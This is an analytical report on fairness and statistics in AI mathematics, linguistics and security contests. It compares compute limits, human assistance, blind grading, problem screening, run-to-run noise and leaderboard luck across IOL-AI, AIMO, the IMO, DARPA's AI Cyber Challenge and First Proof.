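The IOL-AI organisers also ran 15 existing models on the same problems, without the contest's limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, could use up to 128,000 tokens per answer. The olympiad jury then graded five systems by the rules it had used for the students. At least two jurors marked each problem without knowing which system had produced the answers.

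| System | Conditions | Jury score | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No contest limits | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No contest limits | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Best answers from four mid-sized open models | No contest limits | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| Contest winner | One T4, 30 minutes | 5.9 | 19.8 |
| Contest entry in 11th place | One T4, 30 minutes | 2.5 | 14.6 |

A student needed 70.0 points for a gold medal, and Opus would have come fourth among the 255 contestants. Both contest entries would have been in the bottom 5%. The middle row is an upper limit that no working system would reach, because the organisers looked at the solutions to choose the best of the four models' answers to each task.

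The automatic score is the geometric mean of two measures, √(exact match × chrF). Exact match is the share of answers that match the solution exactly, and chrF gives partial credit for matching sequences of characters. The contest winner scored 12.4 on exact match and 31.6 on chrF, for a combined score of 19.8.

This method put the five systems in the same order as the jury did, but it raised the scores of the three weaker ones by about 13 points and lowered those of the two strongest by about four. An answer with a few correct syllables earns some chrF credit even if the system has misunderstood the grammar. The jury also gave marks for explaining the rules, which the program did not score. As a result, the gap between Opus and the contest winner was 55 points by the automatic score and 74 by the jury's.

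Two scoring methods can easily agree on the order of five systems this far apart. The closest pair differed by about five points on the automatic score, which is roughly the range covered by the contest's entire top ten. The jury's marks are therefore evidence of the large gaps between the contest entries and the commercial models, but they can't show that the winner was better than the team in second place.

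Conditions also varied within the panel, where DeepSeek R1 32B had a limit of 32,768 tokens and the other three models in the combined system had 64,000. This difference affects a headline finding by Sánchez and colleagues, that contest entries with 14 billion parameters outperformed models twice their size. The contest winner beat DeepSeek R1 32B, which scored 8.5, but scored lower than Gemma 4 31B (23.2) and Qwen 3.8 27B (39.8).

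How the organisers processed the answers also affected the results. Many models did not follow the required format, so the organisers wrote a program that removed things like extra labels before scoring. The program raised Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 49.6 to 56.4, but left OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 52.2. The organisers sent the two highest-scoring commercial models to the jury, so without the program GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone instead of Gemini. It is reasonable not to deduct points for a stray label, but the clean-up rules are part of the test, and an organiser should settle them before seeing any scores.

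After AIMO's second contest, OpenAI tested commercial models on problems from the contest, using much more computing than Kaggle had allowed. The models solved far more than the winning entry, which had solved 34 out of 50. As with Opus and the linguistics problems, both the model and the amount of computing were different, so the gap does not show how much each contributed.

In Nvidia's own tests, the model from its winning entry improved with more computing alone. It solved 57.9% of the AIME 2025 problems on a single attempt, and 73.3% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. The gain would be smaller in the contest, where the entry already combined several attempts, but the difference shows that a ranking can depend heavily on how many attempts the rules allow.

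A contest with tight limits shows which system works best within those limits. In the AIMO ranking, that means the best system on four L4 GPUs, since no team could win by buying more hardware for the test. Someone who wants to know whether AI can solve these problems at all should look at the strongest models with generous computing. A reader who saw only the IOL-AI leaderboard would have concluded that AI was hopeless at linguistics puzzles, although a commercial model reached gold-medal level on them that same summer.

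Even the generous test can miss some of the strongest systems. The IOL-AI organisers left out Anthropic's Fable 5 because using it meant accepting data retention. Sculley and colleagues suggest that the major providers agree on a common standard against collecting or training on data that may appear in tests. This would make it easier to include commercial models.

### Equal time and unequal computing at the IMO

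The IMO gives AI systems a deadline, but they can still use different amounts of computing power. In 2025 its president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including how much computing power the systems used and whether people had helped.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes one 2026 entry in detail. Three of the AIMO 2 winners helped write the paper. The system was built from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. It worked within the two 4.5-hour sessions, without internet access or outside tools, and official graders gave it 30 out of 42 points, above the gold-medal cutoff of 29.

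The system used three versions of the model, which together wrote 384 initial proofs for each problem. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each. If all 16 judgments of a proof were favourable, the system accepted it. Otherwise, the system rewrote the most promising proofs, using the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds. It then chose which proof to submit using a last round of 48 judgments per proof.

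All this took about 4,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, equivalent to running more than 500 of them throughout both sessions. The winning AIMO 2 entry had 20 GPU-hours on much weaker chips for 50 problems. The two scores can't be compared because IMO problems are harder and require full proofs, but the figures show that systems working under a time limit can still use very different amounts of computing.

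More computing did not always help. Within 100 minutes, after about 1,460 GPU-hours, the system had found all six of the proofs it submitted. It used roughly 3,300 more GPU-hours before the deadline without improving them. The researchers then let the system continue, and after almost eight and a half hours it produced a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave this solution four points out of seven, up from one for the submitted version, and the extra points would have raised the total to 33. The extra time made no difference on Problem 3.

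Huawei and the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu both reported perfect scores of 42 at the same olympiad, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). AI companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a set time, and Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention. Without knowing how much computing power each company used, nobody can say whether the 12-point lead over Nemotron reflects better models or more computing power.

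If an organiser cannot limit computing, it can at least require every team to report how much it used, as Nvidia's researchers reported theirs. Reporting the score at several points during the run is better still. For Nemotron, these interim scores show that a third of the computing would have produced the same 30 points.

### Equal budgets and unequal reliability

An organiser can also give every team the same amount of money. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems found and repaired security flaws in open-source software, running for about 143 hours without human help. Each team received $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models. Giving teams money lets them choose what to buy, including access to commercial models, which sealed execution rules out.

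Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code and records of all seven finalists and concluded that system stability explained most of the gap in scores. The winning system kept scoring in every phase of the final. The second- and third-place systems scored well early, then almost stopped, probably because one very large project filled their disks. The last-place system ran out of memory on the machine that assigned its work and never recovered.

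The team in sixth place had the second-highest score for finding flaws, but it lost most of its repair points because of a bug in the code that submitted its results. The organisers had held three unscored practice rounds with the finalists, but these did not reveal every such problem.

Equal budgets made this a fair contest between complete systems. A company that wants software to run unattended for a week needs it to be reliable, so it is right that crashes lowered scores. But a researcher who wants to know which techniques are best at finding flaws learns much less from the ranking. Zhang and colleagues write that they could not tell whether a low score came from weak techniques, an outage or a poor strategy.

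To get around this, the researchers tested a few common techniques separately on each of the contest's 63 known flaws, under laboratory conditions and with about as much computing as a finalist could have used. A standard automated testing method found 34 of the flaws, and a general-purpose coding agent repaired 33. They estimated that a system applying such ordinary techniques reliably throughout the final would have finished in the top three.

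## Controlling human help and grading blind in the First Proof tests

An organiser can measure computing time much more easily than a person's contribution to a proof. First Proof had this problem in its first round, in February 2026, and changed the design of its test twice, in June and October. All three rounds used ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published.

### February: an open invitation

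In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research, each with a known proof of roughly five pages or less. They put encrypted answers online and promised to release them about a week later, on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including one with web access. They asked participants to share complete transcripts, but had no grading scheme and wrote that the list "should not be considered a benchmark".

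OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company produced its ten proof attempts. It used an unreleased model that was still in training, so different problems went to different versions. The model first solved problems 9 and 10 and then, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising earlier. After hearing from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts themselves.

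Choosing the best of several attempts can by itself make a large difference. Suppose a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of four. A person who looks at four independent attempts and can recognise a correct proof will have one to submit about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), compared with 25% for a single attempt. OpenAI published its attempts on all ten problems, so its failures are visible, but it didn't say how many tries it made at each problem. It acknowledged that the process "was not as clean as we would like".

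Other participants had given their systems varying amounts of help. Scientific American reported that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked, although the rules banned mathematical input from people. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge how much of such work was human.

It was also hard to tell which proofs were right. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the organisers found some nearly impossible to check. OpenAI at first thought its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

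The February problems were new to everyone, but the conditions differed so much that a ranking would have meant very little. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) draw on a lecture by Terence Tao to list the usual weaknesses of AI results in mathematics: companies announce successes and leave out failures, and they often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human guidance. Using the same problems for everyone in February did little to fix the lack of disclosure about cost and human guidance.

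### June: the organisers run the systems

For the second round, the organisers replaced the open contest with tests they ran themselves, running the teams' code on rented machines. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) required entries to call only publicly available models and developers to let the organisers publish the code, logs and outputs. Each entry received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further interaction. The machines could contact model providers and download some papers, but only the organisers could connect to them from outside, so developers could not give the kind of help that OpenAI's staff had given in February.

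People still designed the harnesses and wrote the prompts, but they had to finish before they saw the problems. OpenAI's entry was GPT-5.5 Pro with one short prompt, which the organisers used for every problem. The entries had equal time but no limit on tokens, so they used very unequal amounts of computing.

| Entry | Team | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
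| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro alone | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 (estimate) |

The four systems produced 39 solutions, and at least one system passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil's best result was a proof about an equation with random noise, a problem that had taken the mathematicians who set it four to five weeks to solve. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and it used a different approach from the human solution. No system came close to solving a problem in metric geometry. GPT-5.5 Pro's attempt cited a theorem from an earlier paper that was almost identical to the result it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

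Nature called this the first test to combine research-level problems, questions absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

Technical failures affected two of the four entries. ProofCouncil has no solution to Problem 6, in lattice theory, because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top grade there, since it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro alone on every other problem.

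According to a footnote in the June report, GPT-5.5 Pro's own solution to Problem 6, which the referees found essentially flawless, came from a separate retry. The two entries were therefore treated differently on this problem. If both had received a retry, ProofCouncil would probably have led by seven passes to five, and without any retries it would have led by six to four. Either way, it would have led by two problems instead of one.

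This may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as "six or seven". In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in June. This also implies a June score of seven, not the six in the published verdicts.

The other failure was in Princeton's Momus. Its developers found signs that timing errors had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model, so its single pass is weak evidence about both the harness and Gemini.

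It was fair for crashes to affect the results of DARPA's security contest, but a mathematician whose request fails can send it again. For tests like First Proof, the organisers could decide beforehand to give every entry the same number of retries when a provider's server fails.

### Blind grading and disagreement

About 30 mathematicians graded the June solutions, most of them at a two-day meeting at Harvard. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three specialists. The referees chose between four grades:

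- essentially flawless
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that needs significant work
- reject, for a strategy that nobody can clearly salvage

The first two grades counted as a pass. The organisers told referees who were unsure whether a gap was minor or major to call it minor if they would trust a mathematician who knew the field to fix it, without needing to check the correction themselves. Referees had to give any correct and comprehensible proof a grade of minor revisions or better, however badly it was written or referenced.

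This last rule affected the scores. On Problem 2, about a geometric variant of the Möbius band, ProofCouncil followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, in some places line by line, and reused his labels without citing him. UCLA's solution also reproduced his arguments without credit. The June report says that a human author who did what ProofCouncil did would probably be rejected immediately. Both solutions passed, but they could have lost a point if they had been judged like journal submissions.

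The referees did not know which system had written each solution, but the editors who turned their reports into final verdicts did. The foundation that runs the project had also accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, although it did not use them to pay the editors. An editor could in theory have favoured a donor's model.

There was little room for this, because the referees nearly always agreed on whether a solution should pass. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the individual grades. Referees gave different grades to nine of the 39 solutions, though the editors' written summaries describe two of those nine as unanimous. Only one disagreement was about whether a solution should pass. Two referees wanted minor revisions to UCLA's solution to Problem 7, and a third wanted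 major ones. The editors passed it. If they had sided with the third referee, UCLA would have had four passes instead of five.

The editors used their discretion in other cases without changing who passed. For example, OpenAI's and Princeton's solutions to Problem 7 received the same three grades, one essentially flawless and two minor revisions. The editors rated OpenAI's essentially flawless and gave Princeton's minor revisions. On Problem 8, two of the three referees recommended major revisions to ProofCouncil's solution, but the editors rejected it.

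The agreement is reassuring, though the grades were not entirely independent. The referees worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions, but only for clarification.

Even when referees agree about the mathematics, it can be unclear how much of a problem a solution has to settle. Problem 3 concerns a weighted average of random zeros and ones, each equal to one with probability p. The task is to find all values of p for which the average is at least p with probability at least p. Nobody knows the full answer. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved that this always holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so this partial answer counted as a pass.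 That seems fair given what is known, but a stricter panel could have demanded more.

Grading by specialists is expensive, so teams may want to use AI systems instead. Jiang and colleagues have some evidence on how reliable this is from Ansatz, their own system for mathematical research, which they tried on the June problems in September. In one version, the AI agents that wrote the arguments also reviewed them, and rejected only 3 of 831 submitted results. A separate AI reviewer then rejected 20 of the 206 accepted results it checked. The researchers withdrew one of the seven problems that this version had apparently solved. A team that relied on its system's own review would therefore have reported an inflated score. The true error rate could be higher or lower than these figures suggest, because the researchers did not choose the 206 results at random and the second reviewer was also a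 model.

### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

In June, a wrong proof and a blank page both counted as a failure, so submitting a doubtful proof could not hurt a system's result. But a specialist may need hours to find the error in a wrong proof. In October, First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that the referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to Jiang and colleagues, correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a missing solution scored zero, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a system believes its proof is correct with probability p. Its expected score for submitting the proof is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is positive only when p is above one half, so a system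 with a lower p should submit nothing.

Five systems took part, again with 24 hours and no human input. The organisers allowed longer problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages.

| Entry | Models | Web search | Problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and three others | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
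| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for all ten problems, and ProofCouncil cost $1,888. Humanize, the only entry built on an open-weight model (which anyone can download and run), cost about $2,000, and all its solutions contained major errors. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

Siege, a harness supplied by Anthropic, was the entry that withheld solutions. It submitted only five and got three of the ten problems right, while GPT-6 Astra got seven. Of the proofs they submitted, 60% of Siege's were correct and 70% of Astra's. Siege may have skipped the harder problems, so these percentages don't show that the two were nearly equal. They do show that the number of correct problems is a poor way to report a test with a penalty, because it treats a blank page and a wrong proof the same, as it did in June. An average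 correctness score would give Siege credit for withholding solutions.

Scoring attribution separately addresses the kind of problem Schwartz's paper raised. A solution can now earn full marks for correctness but a low mark for attribution if it fails to credit earlier work. The reviewers found adequate citations in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. Exposition was worse, with a third of ProofCouncil's solutions averaging a negative score.

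Numerical scores also change the effect of a disagreement between referees. If the correctness score is a simple average, a proof that gets 1 from two referees and −1 from a third scores 0.33, which is below the line. Under the June system, the editors could have sided with the majority.

### What caused the differences between entries?

Several entries used the same model in different harnesses, but differences in their scores were not necessarily due to the harness. The closest to a clean comparison is between UCLA's June entry, which used GPT-5.5 Pro in a harness, and GPT-5.5 Pro alone. UCLA's entry cost 41 times as much, but both passed the same five problems, so the harness did not raise the pass count in this round.

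ProofCouncil did better, passing two problems that GPT-5.5 Pro alone had failed, though the server errors kept it from passing one that GPT-5.5 Pro had passed. It also spent its money sensibly, using only $215 in total on the four problems that both entries passed and nearly $3,000 on the five others it completed. This comparison is a little less clean than UCLA's because ProofCouncil made some use of three other models.

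Even when both systems use the same model, a comparison like this cannot separate the effect of the harness's design from the effect of additional computing. ProofCouncil generated about 40 times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 Pro alone. The organisers could have tested whether the design mattered by giving GPT-5.5 Pro alone the same $3,186 budget, which would have let it attempt every problem about 27 times and then choose its own best proof. If it had also solved seven problems this way, ProofCouncil's design would have added little.

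In the October comparison, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, at about 52 times the cost. First Proof attributes the improvement to more computing, but ProofCouncil also used the Pro version of GPT-6 Astra and models from Anthropic and Google, any of which could have contributed.

A harness may also lower a model's score. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra too, but solved three fewer problems than Astra did from a single prompt. Some of the errors may have come from MerLean's other model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

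Neither round isolated the effect of the model, because no harness ran with two different main models on the same problems. In June, Momus differed from the other entries in its model, its harness and its technical failures. In October, Siege used a different model and harness from Astra's entry, had no web search and followed a policy of withholding doubtful proofs.

The same problem affects First Proof's conclusion that open-weight systems are far behind. The organisers tested Kimi K3 only inside Humanize, and the results for GPT-6 Astra show that the harness can matter a great deal. Humanize's poor result may therefore be partly due to its harness or its lack of web search.

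The model probably still explains much of the difference, because one $36 run of GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems while Humanize solved none for about $2,000. The reviewers also judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading model from December 2025. But a single open-weight entry is not enough to measure the gap. Running Kimi K3 with the prompt used for Astra, or running Humanize with Astra as its model, would give a much better estimate. First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027 to learn how the open ones fail. Comparing the two groups will be harder if they get different problems.

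Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark does isolate the model, because it gives each model the same harness and a budget of $300 for each of 68 open mathematical problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. The other four models solved none, so the benchmark cannot rank them, which is a drawback of using extremely hard problems.

Jiang and colleagues ran four reduced versions of the Ansatz harness on the June problems, each with one part changed and all with GPT-5.6 Sol and five AI workers. The version that kept its results in a plain notebook, without recording how they depended on each other, solved eight problems. The version without a map of the ideas it had explored solved seven. The version with no separate reviewer and the version that could not consult another model about strategy solved six each. Each version ran only once, and models did most of the grading, so differences of one or two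 problems are weak evidence about any single part.

The same researchers report that the full Ansatz system passed all ten June problems, but the test was very different from the one in which ProofCouncil passed six. They ran Ansatz three months after First Proof had published the answers, though they blocked web access so that it couldn't look up the solutions. They also lifted the time limit on two problems and intervened once during the work. One of the ten passes was for a partial answer to Problem 3, and human specialists did not referee the proofs. Several of the researchers had also worked on UCLA's entry.

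### Does screening the problems handicap some models?

Before the June round, the organisers let the problems' authors test their problems on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers wanted to remove any problem that a model could solve by a standard method or find in the literature. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers kept. The authors did not test GPT-5.5 Pro because it was not available under an agreement that the provider would keep no data.

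This could be unfair to Momus, which relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its model had already failed every problem in the test, while the other three entries mainly used a model that played no part in the screening. The selection of questions for Humanity's Last Exam has the same weakness. In June, screening with GPT-5.5 probably also handicapped the closely related GPT-5.5 Pro by removing some problems that it would have solved.

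The size of the handicap depends on how many problems the screening removed. Gilbert's insider account, *First Proof, Second Proof*, puts the number of candidates at around 20. The June report mentions only two discarded during screening. A model immediately reduced one to a known result, and for the other, a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

If the organisers had kept both removed problems, and Momus had solved them while GPT-5.5 Pro failed them, Momus would have had three passes out of 12 and GPT-5.5 Pro five. These two removals alone therefore cannot explain Momus's low position. The effect could be larger if authors changed or held back other problems after seeing what the models could do.

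Screening also affects how far the scores generalise. In February, Abouzaid and colleagues described their questions as a sample of what mathematicians are actually working on. The June problems were harder, because the organisers looked for ones that needed an unusual idea and removed the two that models solved easily. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of five out of ten may therefore understate how often it could prove a typical research result.

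The organisers could avoid favouring any entry by screening with models that no entry uses, though these would probably be weaker and miss some easy problems. Or they could keep the current screening and also run every entry on the discarded problems. At June's prices, this would cost about $12 per problem for GPT-5.5 Pro alone and a few hundred dollars for each of the larger harnesses. Readers could then see whether the ranking changes when the discarded problems count.

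## Telling a real difference from noise and luck

In October, ProofCouncil led GPT-6 Astra by nine problems to seven out of ten, by First Proof's count. Another ten problems of the same kind might have put Astra ahead, and so might a second run on the same ten. Judging which system is better requires knowing how much the scores could vary by chance.

### Comparing two entries task by task

Giving all entries the same tasks reduces the role of chance. Suppose entry A solves 34 of 50 problems, as the winner of AIMO's second contest did, and entry B solves 30. Write 1 for a solved problem and 0 for a failed one, and subtract B's result from A's on each problem. The average of the 50 differences is A's lead, 0.08 or eight percentage points. If the problems are a random sample from a large supply of similar ones, the variance of that average is

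(var A + var B − 2 cov) / n

Here n is the number of problems, and var A and var B measure how much each entry's results vary from problem to problem. The covariance, cov, measures the extent to which the two entries succeed and fail on the same problems. It would be zero if they took different tests, but it is usually positive on a shared test because both entries tend to fail hard problems. A test with unusually many hard problems then lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them.

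Suppose the results look like this:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 28 | 6 |
| A fails | 2 | 14 |

The variance of a result that is either 0 or 1 is the share solved times the share failed, so it is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218 for A and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240 for B. The covariance is the share that both solve minus the product of their separate shares, 0.56 − 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.152. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in A's lead, is the square root of the variance:

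- on different tests, √((0.218 + 0.240) / 50) = 0.096, or 9.6 points
- on the same test, √((0.218 + 0.240 − 0.304) / 50) = 0.055, or 5.5 points

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this method, known as paired comparison, for language models. An organiser would need about 190 shared problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true eight-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 560 for each system on separate tests. Because the method needs fewer problems only when the systems share them, it also works for two systems that take the same test a year apart, provided neither has seen the answers.

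With a standard error of 5.5 points, A's lead could easily be luck. A and B had the same result on 42 of the problems, so only the other eight can separate them, and A solved six of those. If the two were equally good, each of the eight would be like a coin toss. A split of 6–2 or a more uneven one, in either direction, occurs in 74 of the 256 possible sequences (p = 0.29), so two equal entries would often end up this far apart. A may still be better, since an approximate 95% interval for its true lead runs from −3 to +19 points.

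With one attempt per problem, a lead of five or fewer problems can never bring p below 0.05 on this exact test, however many problems there are. Even if A solves everything that B solves, five additional problems give a p of 0.06, and six give 0.03. For ProofCouncil and Astra, p is at least 0.5. In the main ranking by Balunovic and colleagues, GPT-5 leads Grok 4 Fast by 0.7 percentage points, or about one problem at most.

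The calculation requires each entry's result on each problem, which First Proof publishes. If a leaderboard lists only total scores, readers have to use the cruder standard error of 9.6 points.

### Running the same system again

A system rarely gets the same score twice, even on the same problems. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a system that solves a problem half the time may solve it in one run and fail it in the next.

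*Model Capability Dominates*, written by an entrant in AIMO's third contest (AIMO 3), measures this run-to-run noise unusually well. The entrant repeatedly submitted gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with the same prompt and settings. The system made up to eight attempts at each problem and took a weighted majority vote, within five hours on a single H100 chip. Over 21 runs, it solved an average of 39.3 of 50 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.7 and a range of 34 to 42.

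The paper's submission log labels only 18 runs as repeats of this baseline. The other three scores in the paper's list, 40, 40 and 38, match those of three submissions with mixed prompts. Without them, the average stays at 39.3 and the standard deviation rises only slightly, to 1.8.

The entrant also tried a prompt that told the model to begin by writing code. Its first run scored 41, and only two of the 21 baseline runs scored higher. Two more runs scored 38 and 34. A team that had stopped after the first run would have adopted a prompt that was probably no better than the original.

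Some of the paper's conclusions are too strong for this much noise. It states that more varied prompts always led to worse results, but its evidence is one run each of three mixtures. Two scored slightly above the baseline average and one slightly below. The effect of changing the model is much clearer. In the same setup, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 35, 28 and 30, while 20 of the 21 baseline runs scored above 35.

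Reruns remove only part of the uncertainty in a score. For an average of 39.3 out of 50, the choice of problems and the run-to-run noise together give a standard error of √(50 × 0.786 × 0.214), or 2.9 problems. Run-to-run noise accounts for about a third of the variance (1.7² = 2.9 out of 8.4), so even an unlimited number of reruns would reduce the standard error only to 2.3 problems. This calculation is rough because it treats the results within a run as independent, although the problems share the same five hours.

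Run-to-run noise can account for most of the uncertainty in a paired comparison. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the entries share, but each entry still has its own good and bad runs. If A and B were both as erratic as the AIMO 3 baseline, run-to-run noise alone would give the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 1.7 × √2 = 2.4 problems, or 4.8 points. This noise would make up about three quarters of the variance behind the 5.5-point standard error. Averaging many runs of each entry would reduce the standard error to about 2.8 points, so an organiser could confirm a true eight-point lead without writing any new problems.

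Run-to-run noise also affects a headline result from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 in its only live run, 37.1 points more than the best student. In five later runs, the general version of the system averaged 521.7, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8.

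The best student scored 498.3 points, so at least one of those five runs would have finished behind that student. All five were far above the gold-medal threshold of 361.1, so the gold medal was safe, but beating every student took a little luck. The live system also had some adaptations for the contest, and the researchers say its higher score is consistent with those adaptations having helped. But its score was 13.7 points above the average, which is well within the spread of the five runs.

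### The best score among many entries

Luck matters most at the top of a large contest, because the highest score wins. AIMO is among the 30 largest contests in Kaggle's history, according to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*.

If 1,000 entries were all exactly as good as the AIMO 3 baseline, with normally distributed noise of the same size, the winner would on average score 5.5 problems above the mean by luck alone. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score would be 39.3 + 3.24 × 1.7 = 44.8. With 100 entries it would be 43.6, and with ten it would be 41.9.

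In a real contest the entries differ in quality, so a top score is partly earned, and entries that share a model and code provide fewer independent chances at a lucky score. But each team can submit many times. *Model Capability Dominates* estimates that its baseline had a 5.6% chance of reaching 42 points in any one run. Over the 42 submissions the author used, the chance of reaching that score at least once would have been 91%.

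If 1,000 teams each submitted such a system 42 times, the normal model predicts one or two scores of 46 or higher. The top AIMO 3 leaderboard score the paper lists is 46. The leading teams had probably improved on the baseline, but a single score of 46 is weak evidence that they had.

A copied program can score below its published result for the same reason. The baseline builds on a public Kaggle notebook whose web address includes the score 44 out of 50, but the baseline averaged 39.3. The author may have changed something that mattered, but we would expect a drop like this when people publish a program because of its best score.

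Some competitors use luck deliberately. In the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, AIMO 3 entrant Nakago (2026) explains how an erratic system could beat a better one. As in AIMO 2, the problems came in random order, and a system had to divide its time without seeing the later ones. A cautious system divided its time sensibly. An aggressive one answered the hardest problems after a few attempts, at the risk of being wrong, which lowered its average score but widened the spread of its scores. Since only the top places won prizes, the wider spread was worth the lower average. Nakago estimated that if 200 teams took the erratic approach, four would reach a score of 45, while a steadier system with a higher average had almost no chance of winning.

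In a made-up example, a system that averages 39.3 with a standard deviation of 1.7 scores 45 or higher about once in 2,500 runs, while one that averages 38 with a standard deviation of 3.4 does so about once in 50. The first system would be the better choice for daily use, but one of the second kind would probably win a contest with 200 entries of each.

Nakago suggests showing systems all the problems at the start, so that results depend less on guessing how much time to save for later problems. Another proposal is to let a system submit several answers with a confidence for each, although this would complicate the scoring and could help teams extract answers from the public leaderboard. Other contests also give entrants an incentive to gamble. Nakago notes that the winning entry in Kaggle's annual contest on predicting American college basketball results usually includes a bet on a particular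 team.

### What a private leaderboard can correct

AIMO 3 had 50 problems for its public leaderboard and another 50 for the private one, according to *SOTAのさらに先へ* (2026), a talk by Yoshihara, a member of Nakago's team. The organisers also ran each submission twice and averaged the two scores. They apparently did this only for the final ranking, since all 42 scores in the log of *Model Capability Dominates* are whole numbers.

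That paper labels its results only as leaderboard scores, but the author received them from daily submissions, so they almost certainly come from the public leaderboard. The top score of 46 almost certainly does too, yet the paper lists it beside the 34 that won AIMO 2, which is a final score on hidden problems. Nakago reports that the order of the teams changed a great deal in AIMO 3's final ranking, and that nobody reached 47, the score required for the overall prize.

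Yoshihara's team fell from 43 on the public leaderboard to 41.5 on the private one. A drop is expected if a team picks a submission partly because it was lucky, but the private problems may instead have been harder for this system. The organisers could use the full results to distinguish these explanations, because harder problems would lower scores throughout the ranking, while luck would mainly lower the scores of teams that had been at the top.

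The team had built its own test of 285 problems to avoid relying on the public leaderboard. On this test, further training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over eight attempts from 77.9% to 78.6%. In a 50-problem contest, this gain amounts to about 0.4 problems, far less than the usual variation between two runs.

Large changes between the two leaderboards are common. In a 2025 contest on understanding short films, 22 teams made 286 valid submissions, and the organisers built the private test from films released while the contest was running. *SF20K Competition 2025* (2026) reports that the rankings shifted substantially, and presents this as confirmation that the design guards against overfitting (tuning a system too closely to the visible test). The design may well do so, but teams of nearly equal strength would also change places by chance, or because the new films suited some systems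 better.

The change can also help a team. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the company's AIMO 2 team was disheartened because its public score had stopped improving in the last days, but its system then rose to first place on the hidden problems.

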